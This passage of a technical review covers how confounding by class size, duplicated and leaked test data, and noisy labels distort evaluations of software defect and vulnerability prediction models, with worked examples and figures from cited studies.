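| Lack of shared data among methods | 0.24 | × 1.33 | × 1.11 |

When size was ignored, the first four measures had a statistically significant link with faults, and the fifth was borderline. Once lines of code were added to the formula, none of the five was significant, but lines of code always were. Some organisations had set limits on such measures in their design guidelines, and El Emam and colleagues argued that the evidence for these limits was now in doubt. El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001) published the journal version under the same title.

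A non-significant result does not prove that a measure has no effect. When a measure closely tracks lines of code, few classes are high on one and low on the other, so 174 classes provide limited evidence about the separate effect of each. The researchers checked for signs that this overlap had made their estimates unstable and found none. They also reached the same conclusions after accounting for which of the 14 programmers had written each class, where they could tell.

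However, when El Emam and colleagues re-analysed another team's data on 32 classes, six design measures, including the number of states a class can be in, were still linked to defects after they allowed for class size.

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that class size is not a confounder. A confounder has to come causally before the feature whose effect it distorts, but developers can measure many design properties at least as early as size. For example, a designer may decide which classes will use each other before anyone has written any code. Evanco also warned that adding size to a defect model can make it internally inconsistent.

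Comparisons between classes of equal length can also be hard to interpret. If two classes have the same number of lines but one has more methods, its methods must be shorter on average. Comparing more, shorter methods with fewer, longer ones is of little use to a developer who wants to know what happens when a class gains a method, because adding a method normally adds lines.

### Confounder or mediator?

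Evanco's objection is about the direction of causation. If larger size causes a class to have more links and more defects, size is a confounder. If links instead make a class grow, and that growth causes defects, size is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect.

The numbers in the worked example fit both accounts. Suppose the team removes the extra links from the 100 highly coupled classes:

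- **If size is a confounder,** the classes stay as large as they were, and the project still has 50 defective classes.
- **If size is a mediator,** many of these classes shrink as they lose links. Their defect rate falls from 34% to 16%, and the project has 32 defective classes.

Adjusting for size gives the right answer in the first case, but in the second it would hide the 18 defects that reducing coupling prevents. When size is a mediator, adjusting for it tests only whether coupling has any effect apart from making classes larger.

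No statistical test on this table can show which account is true, because both predict the same numbers. A researcher needs other evidence, such as a version archive that shows whether classes gained their links before or after they grew. Both accounts may be partly true. A class that does many jobs needs more code and more links, and each link also adds a few lines. In that case, the effect of reducing coupling would usually lie between the two estimates.

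Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, treated size as a possible mediator. They noted that earlier studies had covered few systems. El Emam and colleagues had studied one, and Zhou and colleagues (2014), who also found that size affected the links between design measures and faults, had studied six. Tahir and colleagues examined 23 Java systems with 11,444 classes. They split the link between each of six measures and defects into an indirect part that runs through size and a direct part that does not. They repeated the calculation on 5,000 random resamples of each data set to see how much the results could vary by chance.

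They found mediation by size for coupling between classes in 13 of the 23 systems. For the other measures, they found it in ten or fewer systems when predicting the number of defects, and they described the evidence as inconsistent.

Some of this inconsistency comes from their counting rule, which recorded mediation only if the direct part of the link was also statistically significant. When size accounted for the whole link, no direct part remained, so they recorded no mediation. The results for Mylyn, a part of Eclipse, show this. The shares in the table are calculated from the published estimates.

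| Design measure | Share of the link that runs through size | Direct part significant? | Recorded as mediation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total complexity of the methods | 114% | No | No |
| Lack of shared data among methods | 113% | No | No |
| Number of methods the class can trigger | 102% | No | No |
| Number of classes that refer to it | 77% | No | No |
| Coupling to other classes | 78% | Yes | Yes |
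| Number of classes it refers to | 54% | Yes | Yes |

A share above 100% means that the remaining link is slightly negative. The indirect part was significant for all six measures, but only two counted under the rule. In Xerces, a program for reading structured documents, it was also significant for all six, and four counted under the rule. Size therefore probably matters in more systems than the published counts suggest.

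The analysis also cannot settle Evanco's objection, because adjusting for size would weaken or remove a link in much the same way whether size were a confounder or a mediator. Tahir and colleagues advise teams to test how size influences their own data before deciding whether to adjust for it.

### Predicting and explaining

A team that only wants to know where to look for bugs can use a confounded feature. In the worked example, inspecting the 100 highly coupled classes would find 34 of the 50 defective ones, while inspecting a random half of the project would find about 25. Coupling helps locate the bugs because highly coupled classes are mostly large.

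Coupling becomes a misleading clue if its relationship with size changes. Suppose the same organisation starts a new project in which small classes call each other heavily and most large classes stand alone. Now 80 of the small classes and 20 of the large ones are highly coupled. If the defect rates for each size stay the same, the highly coupled classes include 8 + 8 = 16 defective ones, and the others include 2 + 32 = 34. A model trained only on coupling in the old project would direct the team to the half with fewer defective classes. A model that also used size could still work, because the relationship between size and defects has not changed.

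Cross-validation on the old project would not reveal this, because the training and test classes both come from that project and have the same link between coupling and size.

For someone who wants to prevent defects, a confounded feature is misleading from the start. If size explains the link between coupling and defects, a manager who has developers lower coupling will pay for work that doesn't reduce defects. People make this mistake when they treat a prediction model's most influential features as causes, and perfect labels would not prevent it.

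### Confounded comparisons between methods

Experiments that compare prediction methods can be confounded as well. A review of 208 defect-prediction studies from 2000 to 2010 found that no algorithm was consistently the best. In *Researcher Bias* (2014), Shepperd, Bowes and Hall combined the 42 studies that met their quality criteria and reported enough detail. They converted the studies' 600 results to MCC to compare them on one scale.

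Shepperd and colleagues then used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of scores among possible sources. The sources they considered were the algorithm, the data set, the kind of features and the research group. The algorithm explained 1.3% of the variation and the research group explained 31%, which they took as a sign of unintentional bias. They recommended that researchers analyse results without knowing which method produced them, report their procedures more fully, and run more studies jointly with other groups, which would also reduce the effect of differences in expertise.

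But research groups also differ in the data they use. In *Comments on "Researcher Bias"* (2016), Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues found that 13 of the 23 groups had worked with only one family of data sets. Nine of those 13 used a NASA collection that contains a single kind of feature. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), the association between research group and kind of features was 0.65, and the association between research group and data set was 0.56.

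Analysis of variance can give misleading results when factors overlap like this, because it assigns the first factor in the formula all the explained variation it shares with later ones. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the four factors, each on 1,000 random resamples. Research group and data set tended to look most influential when they came early.

They then looked only at results from the Eclipse data, so that differences between data sets could not interfere. These results came from seven groups and six kinds of features. Because group and features still overlapped, the researchers fitted two separate models:

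| Model | Variation in scores explained by the model | Effect of research group | Effect of kind of features | Effect of algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group and algorithm | 19% | 0.127 | – | 0.122 |
| Features and algorithm | 36% | – | 0.235 | 0.113 |

The effects in the table are partial eta-squared values, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues concluded that research group seemed to have an influence mainly because groups tended to reuse the same data and features.

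In *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017) answered that the re-analysis used only 21% of their original data. The Eclipse data may not be typical of the rest. The two-model comparison also leaves some doubt, because if each group prefers its own features, including features in a model can make differences between the groups look like effects of the features. On the Eclipse data, the algorithm had about as much effect as the research group, which does not fit well with the original 1.3%.

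Further statistical analysis of the same 600 results is unlikely to resolve the question. That would take new results in which the factors vary independently, such as those from several groups running the same algorithms on the same data with the same features. The small, highly coupled classes in the worked example serve the same purpose.

Comparisons of programming languages have a similar problem, because teams choose a language to suit the project. An operating system in C and a website in JavaScript differ in purpose, age and number of users, and any of these could affect how many bugs people find. In 2014, Baishakhi Ray and co-workers compared 17 languages across 729 projects on GitHub. They adjusted for several factors, including each project's age and size, and reported modest links between language and the number of bug fixes.

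In 2019, Emery Berger and co-workers re-analysed the data, corrected several faults and found statistically significant links for only four languages, all of them very small. One fault was that the original study had counted ".ts" files as TypeScript, although many of them contained translations of a program's on-screen text. Adjusting for size and age cannot correct measurement errors like this or remove the influence of unmeasured differences between projects.

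### Models that learn the wrong signal

Neural networks can also rely on spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in the data set but do not reflect the property the model is meant to detect. This is a particular risk in vulnerability detection because the examples often lack the information needed to judge whether the code is vulnerable.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, reviewed 81 papers from leading conferences and journals on using machine learning to detect vulnerabilities, and found that in 88% of them a model judged each function on its own. One function in their data crashes if its caller passes in a 0, but the model never sees the caller's code.

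To find out how common this is, two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of three data sets: Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul. Of these, 151 were truly vulnerable. For all 151, the researchers needed information from outside the function to recognise the flaw, usually what values its callers pass in or what another function returns. They also took 90 functions labelled as safe and tried to invent a surrounding program in which each would be dangerous, and they succeeded with 82.

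These figures depend on a strict standard. If a function copies data without checking the length, the researchers treat its safety as undecided, because every caller might check the length first. A human reviewer would probably still mark the function as risky, and a model could reasonably do so too. When developers could have fixed a flaw in either a function or its caller, the researchers counted only the called function as vulnerable, which makes it more likely that judging the function requires seeing its callers. Partial clues within a function could therefore explain why a model does better than chance, but they do not easily explain the best published F1 on Big-Vul, 0.96.

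Risse and colleagues then trained a model only on the number of times each word appears in a function, which leaves out the order of the words and so the logic of the code. They used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares the model's F1 with the best published result and with the score from flagging every function, which can be calculated from the share of functions labelled vulnerable.

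| Data set | Share labelled vulnerable | F1 from flagging everything | F1 from word counts | Best published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

On Big-Vul, word counts come close to the best model. On Devign, F1 is not very informative, because flagging every function as vulnerable scores almost as well as the best model. Accuracy is more useful there, since the two labels are almost equally common. Word counts reach 63% and the best model 68%, while calling every function safe would give about 52%. On DiverseVul, word counts do no better than flagging every function, so the best model must be using something else, though this may not be the flaw itself.

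Words could predict the labels for several reasons. Some words are names typical of a particular project, and if an unusually high share of that project's functions are labeled "vulnerable", the project would be a confounder because it influences both the vocabulary and the label. Chromium, which accounts for many of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions, may be one such project. Near-copies of the same function in the training and test sets would also help a model that remembers words. Risse and colleagues did not test these explanations. They acknowledge that they have not proved that published models rely on such cues, only that the data sets allow a model to score well without detecting flaws.

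#### Simple code measures against language models

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with 23 simple code measures, such as the number of loops, local variables and memory allocations. They used PrimeVul, a collection of 224,533 C and C++ functions, 2.7% of them vulnerable. Its test functions come from later commits than its training functions.

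They trained an ensemble of standard classifiers on the 23 measures and compared it with five language models built for code, which they trained on the labelled functions. They also prompted two general-purpose models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to reason step by step about a sample of 2,000 functions, with no extra training.

| Method | Number of parameters (adjustable values) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
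| UniXcoder | 125 million | 0.207 |
| 23 code measures | 7 million | 0.203 |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 0.195 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 6.7 billion | 0.186 |
| LineVul | 125 million | 0.185 |
| StarCoder 2 | 7.2 billion | 0.171 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not published | 0.058 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 0.053 |
| Random guessing | – | 0.044 |

The difference between UniXcoder and the 23 measures is well within the variation between training runs. The number of local variables alone gave more than 90% of the F1 that all 23 measures achieved. Longer functions tend to have more local variables, so length may explain much of this result too.

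Equal scores do not show that two methods work in the same way, so Weissberg and colleagues ran four tests on the trained language models:

1. **Access:** they checked whether the measures could be recovered from a model's internal representation of a function. For UniXcoder, a simple linear formula explained 91% of the variation in the size of a function's syntax tree (a diagram of its grammatical structure).
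2. **Added information:** they gave the models the 23 measures as extra input. The average F1 changed by less than 0.0014, which suggests that the measures told the models nothing new.
3. **Correlation:** they compared the measures with the models' predictions and found that the two were correlated.
4. **Causation:** they altered the code and checked whether the predictions changed along with the measures.

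The fourth test compared changes in the measures with changes in the models' predictions between earlier and later versions of each function. The versions came from the project's history, because artificial edits might produce code unlike anything the models had seen. Changes in the measures explained 42% of the variation in the changes in UniXcoder's predictions, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul. For the two larger models, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, the figure was close to zero.

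This is weaker evidence of causation than it may appear. A real commit that adds 30 lines changes the measures, but it also changes the function's logic, its names and the other functions it calls. The commit is a possible confounder because it can influence both the measures and the prediction. Weissberg and colleagues recognise that nobody can change one measure without changing other parts of the code. They think their figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because a linear formula misses more complicated relationships.

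The near-zero results could mean that the larger models analyse the code more deeply, or that they rely on simple features not among the 23. Weissberg and colleagues favour the second explanation, because deeper analysis should have produced better scores. They recommend that researchers always compare new detectors with a classifier trained on code measures, which takes ten minutes to train.

These results apply to models that see one function at a time and cannot run it. The two general-purpose models are also several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The AI agents that Zhang and Chen used in 2026 to check vulnerability labels could build and attack the real program. But they started from functions that a data set already listed as vulnerable, which is easier than searching a whole program for an unknown flaw.

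A detector also can't easily produce a successful attack by relying on spurious correlations with a function's words or measurements, because the input has to trigger the flaw in the actual program. Risse and colleagues suggest that future detectors should produce such an attack as proof instead of a yes-or-no label. They doubt that showing models the surrounding code would be enough by itself, because a model could still score well on these data sets without using it.

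## How do duplicates and leaked test data make a model look better than it is?

A model can do well on a test because information from the test examples reached it during training, which researchers call data leakage. In software data this often happens by accident, as when the duplicates in D2A let a model answer from memory.

### Why code repeats

Programmers copy whole files from one project into another. *DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) examined 428 million files from 4.5 million GitHub projects and found only 85 million distinct ones. This sample excluded forks, which are copies of an entire project that people make to develop it separately. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024) examined almost 108 million projects and found that 80% contained at least one file copied from another project.

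Code also repeats within a project. Croft and colleagues found successive versions, renamed copies, and families of nearly identical functions, such as one that starts a process and one that stops it.

Collection scripts can add more duplicates. TSSB-3M, a collection of 3.3 million bugs, has fewer than a million distinct ones, according to *Bogus Bugs, Duplicates, and Revealing Comments* (2025). Its creators identified each bug by its commit and the name of its repository (the project's store of code), but the same commit can appear in several repositories.

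Researchers call similar pieces of code clones and usually sort them into four types. Suppose a function uses a loop to add up the prices in a shopping basket:

- **Type 1:** the copy differs only in spacing, layout or comments.
- **Type 2:** it may also use other names or fixed values, such as "amount" instead of "price".
- **Type 3:** it also has statements that someone added, removed or changed, such as a line that skips negative prices.
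- **Type 4:** it does the same job with different code, such as a call to a ready-made sum function.

Types 1 and 2 have clear definitions, but *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) notes that researchers may disagree about how similar two pieces of code must be to count as Type 3 or 4. Any published duplication rate therefore depends on the similarity threshold chosen.

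### What copies do to a score

*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) was the first systematic study of how duplicates affect models trained on code. The effect depends on where the copies are.

Duplicates in the training set make some examples count several times, so the model fits them at the expense of others. If a duplicated example has a wrong label, the error counts several times too.

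Copies within the test set can raise or lower the score. Suppose a model is right on 50 of 100 distinct functions, and the test set contains 100 extra copies of one of them. The score is 75% if the model is right about that function and 25% if it is wrong.

Copies that appear in both sets usually raise the score. Suppose a test set has 1,000 functions, and 400 of them are also in the training set. The model answers those 400 correctly from memory and gets half of the 600 new ones right:

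score = (400 + 300) / 1,000 = 70%

On new code, the model is right 50% of the time. A second model might memorise less and generalise better, getting 75% of the copied functions and 60% of the new ones right. It would score (300 + 360) / 1,000, or 66%, so a researcher comparing the two scores would choose the first model, even though it is worse on new code.

Allamanis checked ten published collections of code for near-copies. Two files counted as duplicates if they shared at least 80% of the distinct names and fixed values found across both, and at least 70% when repeated uses were counted. The collections' creators had already removed exact file copies, but between 5% and 69% of the entries in each collection were still duplicates.

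To measure the effect, Allamanis trained a small neural network on JavaScript files to predict the next word or symbol in a program. Its accuracy was 55% on a test set that included copies of training files and 49% on one without them. For names that programmers had chosen, accuracy fell from 18% to 9%. A rare name is hard to predict unless the file was in the training data. Enlarging the network widened the gap between the two scores, probably because a larger network can memorise more.

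Larger models do not always lose more. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani and Ghafari, 2026) studies models that look for passwords and access keys left in code. The usual benchmark, SecretBench, has 97,479 examples. For 69% of them, the code around the secret is identical to that in another example. The researchers trained four models on a subset of 23,352 examples, first with all the copies, then with only one example from each set of exact copies. Finally, they tested the models only on examples with no copy or near-copy. The table gives the MCC of three of the models.

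| Model | All copies kept | Exact copies removed | Tested only on unique examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| LSTM (a neural network that reads text in order) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| GraphCodeBERT (a language model for code) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

GraphCodeBERT's performance dropped the least, perhaps because it had already been trained on 2.3 million other functions. Unique examples may also be harder than repeated ones, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

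### A repair model that fell from 44% to 9%

The model VulRepair takes a vulnerable function and writes a repair, which counts as correct only if it exactly matches the developers' repair. Its creators reported 44% accuracy. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, trained it six times from different random starting points and measured an average accuracy of 40%. Some of the repairs puzzled them because the model could not have worked them out from the vulnerable code alone.

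The data came from merging two overlapping collections, Big-Vul and CVEfixes. Of the 1,615 distinct test examples, 796 were also in the training set. Yadav and Wilson removed them in two ways:

| Version of the data | Distinct training examples | Distinct test examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared examples kept | 5,183 | 1,615 | 40% |
| Shared examples removed from the training set | 4,387 | 1,615 | 9% |
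| Shared examples removed from the test set | 5,183 | 819 | 13% |

Removing examples from the training set also gives the model less to learn from, which could explain part of the fall to 9%. The last row avoids this problem, but accuracy there is still only a third of the replicated figure. If the model gets 13% of new examples right, it must get about two-thirds of the shared ones right to average 40%.

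*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) used another check that does not change the training set. It trained a model once, then compared its accuracy on test images that had a near-copy in the training set with its accuracy on the others. The study also found that removing duplicates lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points in the four data sets with substantial leakage and made no measurable difference in the two with little or none.

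Yadav and Wilson first trained four models on a deduplicated collection of more than 500,000 ordinary bug fixes, then on a stricter version of the vulnerability data. VulRepair's accuracy rose from 10% to 19%, and UniXcoder's rose from 6% to 26%. The earlier low scores therefore do not show that models cannot learn to repair code.

### Leaks without copies

Splitting examples at random can also leak test data, because the model may learn from commits made after the ones it is tested on. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, call this time travel. For example, the training set may contain the repaired version of a function while the test set contains the older, vulnerable version. In real use, a model has to judge code before anyone has written the repair. Defect prediction has the same problem. *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project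 Defect Prediction Models* (2019) points out that ordinary cross-validation ignores dates and so can train a model on data newer than its test data.

Related examples can leak information even if they are not copies. Ding and colleagues found a commit to QEMU, a computer emulator, that fixed the same flaw in several functions in the same way. A random split had divided these functions between the training and test sets, so a model could learn the fix from one function and recognise it in another.

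Gurov noticed this kind of leak because a result looked too good. A model that predicted whether a line of code would be deleted reached an AUC of 0.92, but its training and test sets contained lines from the same commits. Lines that are added together are often deleted together, so a model that has seen what happened to one line can often predict what happened to its neighbours.

Gurov later scored another model by how often it correctly predicted which of two lines would survive longer, where guessing scores 0.5. For lines that developers removed in bulk or with their file, the model scored 0.71 when Gurov split the data by file. Training on older lines and testing on newer ones lowered that score by 0.11, about half of the model's lead over guessing. For lines that developers changed in small edits, the score fell by only about 0.05.

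### Splitting by project and by date

Researchers can keep related examples together by putting all the code from a project in either the training set or the test set. In one Java collection, Allamanis found that 24% of test files had a copy in the training set after a random split, compared with 9% after a split by project. Some copies remained because projects share files, so researchers still need to remove duplicates when they split by project. They also need to do so when they split by date, because developers paste old code into new files.

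Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, trained four vulnerability detectors on different splits of 30,637 Java functions. The split by date used vulnerabilities published before 2023 for training and those published from July 2023 onwards for testing. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Model | Random split | Split by project | Split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
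| CodeBERT | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

CodeBERT scored zero because it flagged nothing at the standard 50% cut-off. On the split by project, it ranked functions by risk about as well as UniXcoder did, so a lower cut-off would have given it a better F1. The zeros therefore exaggerate its drop in performance. DeepSeek-Coder did badly on unfamiliar projects, but its score barely fell on later flaws, so the two splits evidently test different abilities. A company that wants to scan other people's code needs the result by project, while a team that retrains a model on its own history needs the result by date.

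*From Lab to Reality* (2025) likewise warns that good scores on random or project-based splits do not show that a model can detect vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data. *Direction for Detection* (Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 87 influential papers on vulnerability detection and found no significant rise over time in the F1 scores reported on the three most popular data sets. It adds that papers split and deduplicate the data differently, so the scores are hard to compare.

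### Testing a function before and after its repair

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to address these problems together. They merged four older collections, stripped out spacing and line breaks, and kept one copy of each function. Stripping the spacing matters because DiverseVul, an earlier collection, was cleared of exact copies without this step, and 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions still had a copy in the training set. The share was 12.7% in Big-Vul and 18.9% in CVEfixes.

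They also tightened the labels. A function counts as vulnerable only if it is the one function that a security repair changed, if the official description of the flaw names it, or if the description names its file and the repair changed no other function there. When three reviewers checked samples of 50 functions, they agreed with 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those based on descriptions. The oldest 80% of the examples form the training set, the next 10% are for adjusting the model, and the newest 10% form the test set. Functions from the same commit stay in the same set.

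PrimeVul also has 5,480 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text. In the earlier example of a function that copies data into a 64-byte buffer, the repaired version would differ only by a length check. A model classifies each version separately, and a pair counts as correct only if the model flags the vulnerable version and not the repaired one. Recognising the project or the typical size of a vulnerable function does not help, because these are almost the same for both versions.

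Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder 2, a language model for code, to detect vulnerable functions. Its F1 was 0.68 when they trained and tested it on Big-Vul, but 0.18 on PrimeVul. Each PrimeVul test pair contains a vulnerable function and its fixed version. The model classified both correctly in only 2.3% of pairs and labeled both as safe in 88%.

Leakage explains only part of the fall in F1. PrimeVul also has different labels and a smaller share of vulnerable functions. The smaller share lowers F1 because false alarms more easily outnumber correct flags. Croft and colleagues had found that removing duplicates barely changed a model's score on Big-Vul.

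Researchers still use these pairs. *SBVUL* (2026) chose them for a new detector because they are free of duplicates and split by date. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) used PrimeVul to compare systems that look up known flaws before judging a function. In a separate test with ideal background knowledge supplied, accuracy on pairs was still only 51%.

### Scores that follow the number of flags

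Paired data can also mislead if researchers compute F1 on the single functions instead of scoring whole pairs. Consider a model that knows nothing and flags a fixed share of whatever it sees. On 100 pairs, it would on average produce these results:

| Share of functions flagged | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | 9 | 49 | 21 | 0.38 |
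| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 1 | 9 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

F1 rises with the number of flags, even though the model learns nothing. The number of pairs with both answers right is also an imperfect measure, because guessing at random gets 25. Subtracting the pairs with both answers wrong gives zero in every row, so any score above zero shows that the model responds to the repair.

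Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) made this comparison for 68 language models in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. The table gives the results for four of the models on 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.67 |
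| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.52 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have the same F1, but Grok got both functions right in more than twice as many pairs. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Coder got about the same number of pairs right, but GPT-5.2 has a much higher F1 because it flags more functions. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran seven models on six sets of pairs. Across the 42 combinations, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions. Its rank correlation with the share of pairs in which the model got both right was 0.16, which could be due to chance.

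For 37 of the 68 models, the share of pairs with both answers right differed from the share with both wrong by no more than the margin of error. The largest difference was 22 points. Sixty-four models gave both functions in a pair the same answer more often than expected by chance, so their answers depended mainly on the text the two versions have in common.

The models may still hold information that their answers do not use. Cichoń and Dmitruk fitted a simple linear formula to the models' internal activity, and it typically picked the vulnerable version in 78% of pairs of nearly equal length. But the formula relied on code that the repair had added. When the repair had removed code, the formula was right in only about 55% of pairs. Repaired functions are longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so a test that shows a model both versions at once would have to rule out length as a clue.

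The study used a single wording of the prompt. Each model saw only one function at a time, so, given what Risse and colleagues found, it may have been impossible to work out the answer for some of these pairs. Nobody measured how well people do on them, and the scores are weak evidence of how well agents that can run the whole program would do.

### When duplicates belong in the data

Real projects contain a lot of copied code, so removing every duplicate can make a test less realistic. In the worked example, 70% is a fair forecast for a team if 40% of its functions are familiar, as in the test set. If only 10% are familiar, the same model would be right 55% of the time. Reporting separate scores for copied and new code would let each team work out what accuracy to expect.

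Allamanis recommends asking what data a tool will receive in use. A tool that completes code as a developer types will seldom receive duplicates, because developers paste copied code instead of typing it. JSNice, which suggests readable names for JavaScript variables, receives them often. Its makers told Allamanis that users often submit code bundled with various versions of common libraries, so the tool has to be trained and tested on all of them. Allamanis agreed that duplicates belong in the data for that use.

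Recognising copies of known vulnerabilities is useful, but a search tool can do it without a trained model. A team that pays for a trained detector presumably wants it to find flaws that nobody has recorded yet, so the relevant score is the one on new code.

Duplicates in the training set can help or hurt a model. Most of the models that Allamanis tested did slightly better on new code when the training set had no duplicates. JSNice's accuracy fell from 34% to 29%, perhaps because it had fewer examples to learn from. Near-copies can also teach a model to cope with small variations. Allamanis therefore suggests keeping them but reducing their weight, so that each of five copies counts as a fifth of an example.

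## How can errors be found when the true values are unknown, and does removing them help?

A researcher who doubts a label usually has no correct answer to compare it with. They can instead compare it with a person's judgement, a second record of the same thing, or a model's prediction. All of these can be wrong too, so every method misses some errors and raises some false alarms.

### Checking a sample by hand

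The most direct method is to have people read the original records behind a random sample of examples. Two raters should work separately before discussing anything, because their disagreements show how clear the question is. Croft and colleagues did this in their audit of vulnerability labels, using two raters with two to five years of experience in software security.

The share of labels on which two raters agree is a poor measure by itself, since two people who guess will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters check 70 labels:

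| | Second rater: label correct | Second rater: label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: label correct | 35 | 8 | 43 |
| First rater: label wrong | 5 | 22 | 27 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 70 |

They agree on 57 of the 70, or 81.4%. The first rater accepts 43 of 70 labels and the second accepts 40 of 70, so if they answered independently they would both accept a label 35.1% of the time and both reject it 16.5% of the time. Agreement by chance is therefore 51.6%, and kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the raters covered:

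kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.814 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.62

The raters in Croft's audit agreed about as well.

Kappa depends on how common errors are. If the raters again agreed on 57 labels, but accepted all 57, and the 13 disagreements split seven and six, kappa would be −0.10. Each rater would accept about 90% of the labels, so they would agree 83% of the time by chance. Careful raters can therefore get a low kappa on a nearly clean data set.

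The size of the sample limits what it can show. At 90% confidence, the margin of error for a share p in a sample of n is:

margin = 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Big-Vul, where 32 of 70 labels were wrong, this gives an error rate of 46%, plus or minus 10 points. The samples are large enough to show that Big-Vul has a higher error rate than Devign, where 14 of 70 labels were wrong. They are too small to rank the causes of Devign's errors, which accounted for only six, five and three labels. Halving the margin takes four times as many functions. Even if a sample of 70 contained no errors, the full dataset could still have an error rate of about 4%, or 4,000 wrong labels in 100,000.

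Checking a sample gives an error rate but leaves the rest of the data uncorrected, and checking everything takes a long time. Risse's team spent about half an hour on each "vulnerable" function it examined. At that pace, one person would need about three years to check Big-Vul's roughly 10,900 "vulnerable" functions. *Active learning* can reduce the work by letting models choose which examples people label next, usually those on which the models disagree. *ActiveClean* (2023) used a committee of models in this way to label individual lines in security fixes. It reached an F1 of 0.70 with 400 additional labelled examples, while the models it was compared with needed 2,000.

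The result of an audit also depends on its rules. Risse and colleagues found a smaller share of correct labels in Devign than the 80% that Croft and colleagues had found. Risse's team said the gap arose because the earlier audit counted all functions, including safe ones, but Croft and colleagues say they focused on functions labelled vulnerable. A more likely reason is that the two teams used different standards for unclear cases and for flaws that developers could have fixed in more than one function.

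Auditors can also look at the wrong thing. Yadav and Wilson point out that the data and code for VulRepair had earned an Association for Computing Machinery badge that requires an independent audit. That audit evidently missed the test examples that were also in the training set.

### Comparing two records of the same thing

If two measurements of the same thing disagree, at least one is probably wrong, and a program can find the disagreement without anyone reading the original records. Researchers call this triangulation.

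Suppose a file is identical in releases 1.0 and 1.1 of a program, which came out in January and June. In September, developers fix a bug in it. A rule that marks a file as defective in any release from the six months before a fix would label this file "clean" in 1.0 and "defective" in 1.1, although the code is the same.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets*, searched five collections for inconsistent labels, ignoring blank lines and comments, and found them in more than 90% of the releases. The collections had used various labelling methods, including time windows, SZZ and developers' own lists of affected versions. Even the semi-automatic method that Herbold's team designed to improve on SZZ produced inconsistent labels. Training on data with these labels could considerably change a model's predictions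 and its ranking of the most important features, so Liu and colleagues advise removing files with such labels before training.

They call the labels only "suspected" noise because unchanged code can start to fail when something outside it changes. For example, a program may work until the system it runs on upgrades a library, in which case both labels are right. When one label is wrong, it is often impossible to tell which without the bug reports. Removing every copy of the file then discards a correct label along with the wrong one.

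The method takes little effort but finds only errors that the two records do not share. A file with a bug that nobody has reported is labeled "clean" in every release, so its labels agree. The method also cannot compare files that change between releases.

### Flagging the labels that a model gets wrong

Classification filtering uses a model as the second opinion:

1. Split the files into ten parts.
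2. Train a model on nine parts and predict the labels in the tenth.
3. Repeat until every file has a prediction from a model that did not see it in training.
4. Flag each file whose prediction differs from its label, then delete it or correct the label.

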